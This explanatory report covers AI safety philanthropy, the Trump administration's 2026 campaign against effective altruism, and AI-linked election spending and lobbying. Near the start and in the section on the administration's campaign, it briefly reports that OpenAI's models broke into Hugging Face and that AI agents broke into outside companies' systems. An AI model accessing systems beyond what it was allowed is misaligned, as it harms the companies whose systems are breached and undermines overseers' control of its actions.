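Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. One example is Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI brought Redwood in after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.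 Most of Coefficient Giving's money so far came from Facebook, so the argument applies more to future grants than to Redwood's.

### Do the ties soften the proposals?

People who think licensing would entrench large companies suspect the donors of wanting too much regulation, while some who want stricter rules suspect them of wanting too little. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists were too closely tied to the industry and too receptive to the idea of AI inheriting the future, and that humanists should lead instead.

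Dan Hendrycks, a former grantee who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a similar criticism on the same website, warning that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs.

A long pause in AI development would probably reduce the value of Anthropic's shares, and with it the grants that many safety groups hope to receive. This conflict of interest could influence a group without any instruction from a donor, because the group could avoid proposals that might offend a future funder.

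The record up to 2024 does not fit this charge well. Muehlhauser favoured licensing in 2023 despite his seat on Anthropic's board, while Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed it. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm sponsored SB 1047, and Anthropic asked California to weaken the bill. But these groups took their positions before anyone expected gifts as large as the present ones.

More recently, safety advocates publicly attacked Anthropic's 2026 draft bill, and the company agreed to revise it, so the prospect of money has not silenced everyone. A group that privately decided not to ask for a pause would be harder to detect, because that decision leaves no document to compare with a law.

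### The Trump administration's campaign

In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning using regulation to benefit itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

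The attacks widened to include effective altruism in September 2026, after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems and several industry leaders called for slower development. On 14 September Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that "the whole thing is a hoax". In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) described the president's attacks on people who warn about AI as increasingly personal.

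The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" that week, and one of its under secretaries, Emil Michael, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". Sacks called the organizations linked to the movement a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Scribner (2026) in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration's online campaign cast effective altruists as the enemy.

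A memo by one of Trump's political advisers then circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that the adviser claimed effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people behind the network. The adviser also criticized longtermism for putting "future hypothetical people over the living". The memo is partisan and was written to persuade Trump. The groups that made the 2023 proposals had mostly left future generations out of their arguments to governments, so it was their opponents who raised the subject.

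Anthropic's leaders deny belonging to the movement. Daniela Amodei said of the label, "I don't identify with that terminology". Her denial may be sincere, but the family and financial ties remain.

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published a more detailed version of the accusation. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" to win support for a government-ordered slowdown. His main example was an open letter of 28 July in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI research. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organize it. Wang traced Encode's funding to longtermist donors and noted that one of Guidelight's leaders had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund.

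Wang's evidence shows that a network with shared funders helped to organize a campaign, but not that the network invented the danger. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in a week before the letter, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk were among those who called for slower development, although they had commercial reasons not to. The link through Longview is also weak, because the FTX fund collapsed in 2022 and Guidelight's leader worked at Longview from 2024.

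Criticism also comes from the left. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in the left-leaning New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. That is hard to reconcile with the White House's description of a movement trying to hold the industry back, though each description could fit different members.

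### Where public concern comes from

A Politico poll found that 63% of Americans think AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Nolan and Forlini observed that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the administration began its campaign. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 57% of voters said AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But AI ranked 29th as a priority among 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, although it had risen faster than any other issue.

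Longtermist groups may have caused some of this worry. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines raised, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, people's belief that AI could cause an existential disaster, and the public has seen several years of such headlines. But much of the hostility concerns other things, such as AI data centres, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when campaigns talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They also found that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public mobilization. Such warnings would therefore have been one of the less effective ways for the movement to manufacture alarm, if that was its aim.

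### Election spending and lobbying

In the 2026 elections, AI companies and their investors paid for much of the campaigning on both sides. Most of the spending came from super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.

Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws, launched in August 2025. Its network had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another major donor. Meta and Google backed other super PACs, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

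Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave the network's nonprofit arm $20 million in early 2026, and Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) described the company as that arm's only disclosed donor. Anthropic stipulated that the money could not pay for election campaigns. Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network's super PAC, and other Anthropic executives and staff contributed much of the rest of its second-quarter income, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

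Groups favouring safety rules outspent those favouring lighter regulation in the primaries, by nearly $28 million to $22 million as of late June, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. More than 40% of the primary money went to one race, in which Alex Bores, co-author of New York's RAISE Act, sought a seat in Congress. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $21.3 million from the two networks, while Rogelberg's $27 million includes other groups.

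Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and told both companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". Neither network could claim a clear victory, since one had failed to elect Bores and the other had helped to defeat him, but the winner also supported regulation.

The networks' spending was little more effective in the general election. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate there, its largest outlay on a competitive race, and the candidate lost. Most Republicans backed by either camp in close races also lost.

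The table sets these sums beside the donors' grants and the companies' lobbying. The categories differ, so it shows only the rough scale.

| Money | Period | Amount | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's main grants to six policy groups | 2019 to 2024 | About $153 million | Research, fellowships and running costs |
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants | 2025 | About $400 million (estimate) | Technical research and policy |
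| Future of Life Institute's spending | 2025 | $46.2 million | Advocacy, grants and other work |
| Federal lobbying by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft | 2022 | Nearly $69 million | All subjects, not only AI |
| AI super PACs' spending on congressional races | 2026 elections | $79 million | Campaigns on both sides |

The grants to the six groups averaged about $26 million a year, well under half of what the five companies spent on lobbying in 2022. Coefficient Giving's AI safety budget has since grown to several times that lobbying total, so the donors can no longer be called small compared with the industry. However, much of their money pays for laboratory research, and the companies also employ lawyers, policy staff and researchers whose cost does not appear in lobbying reports.
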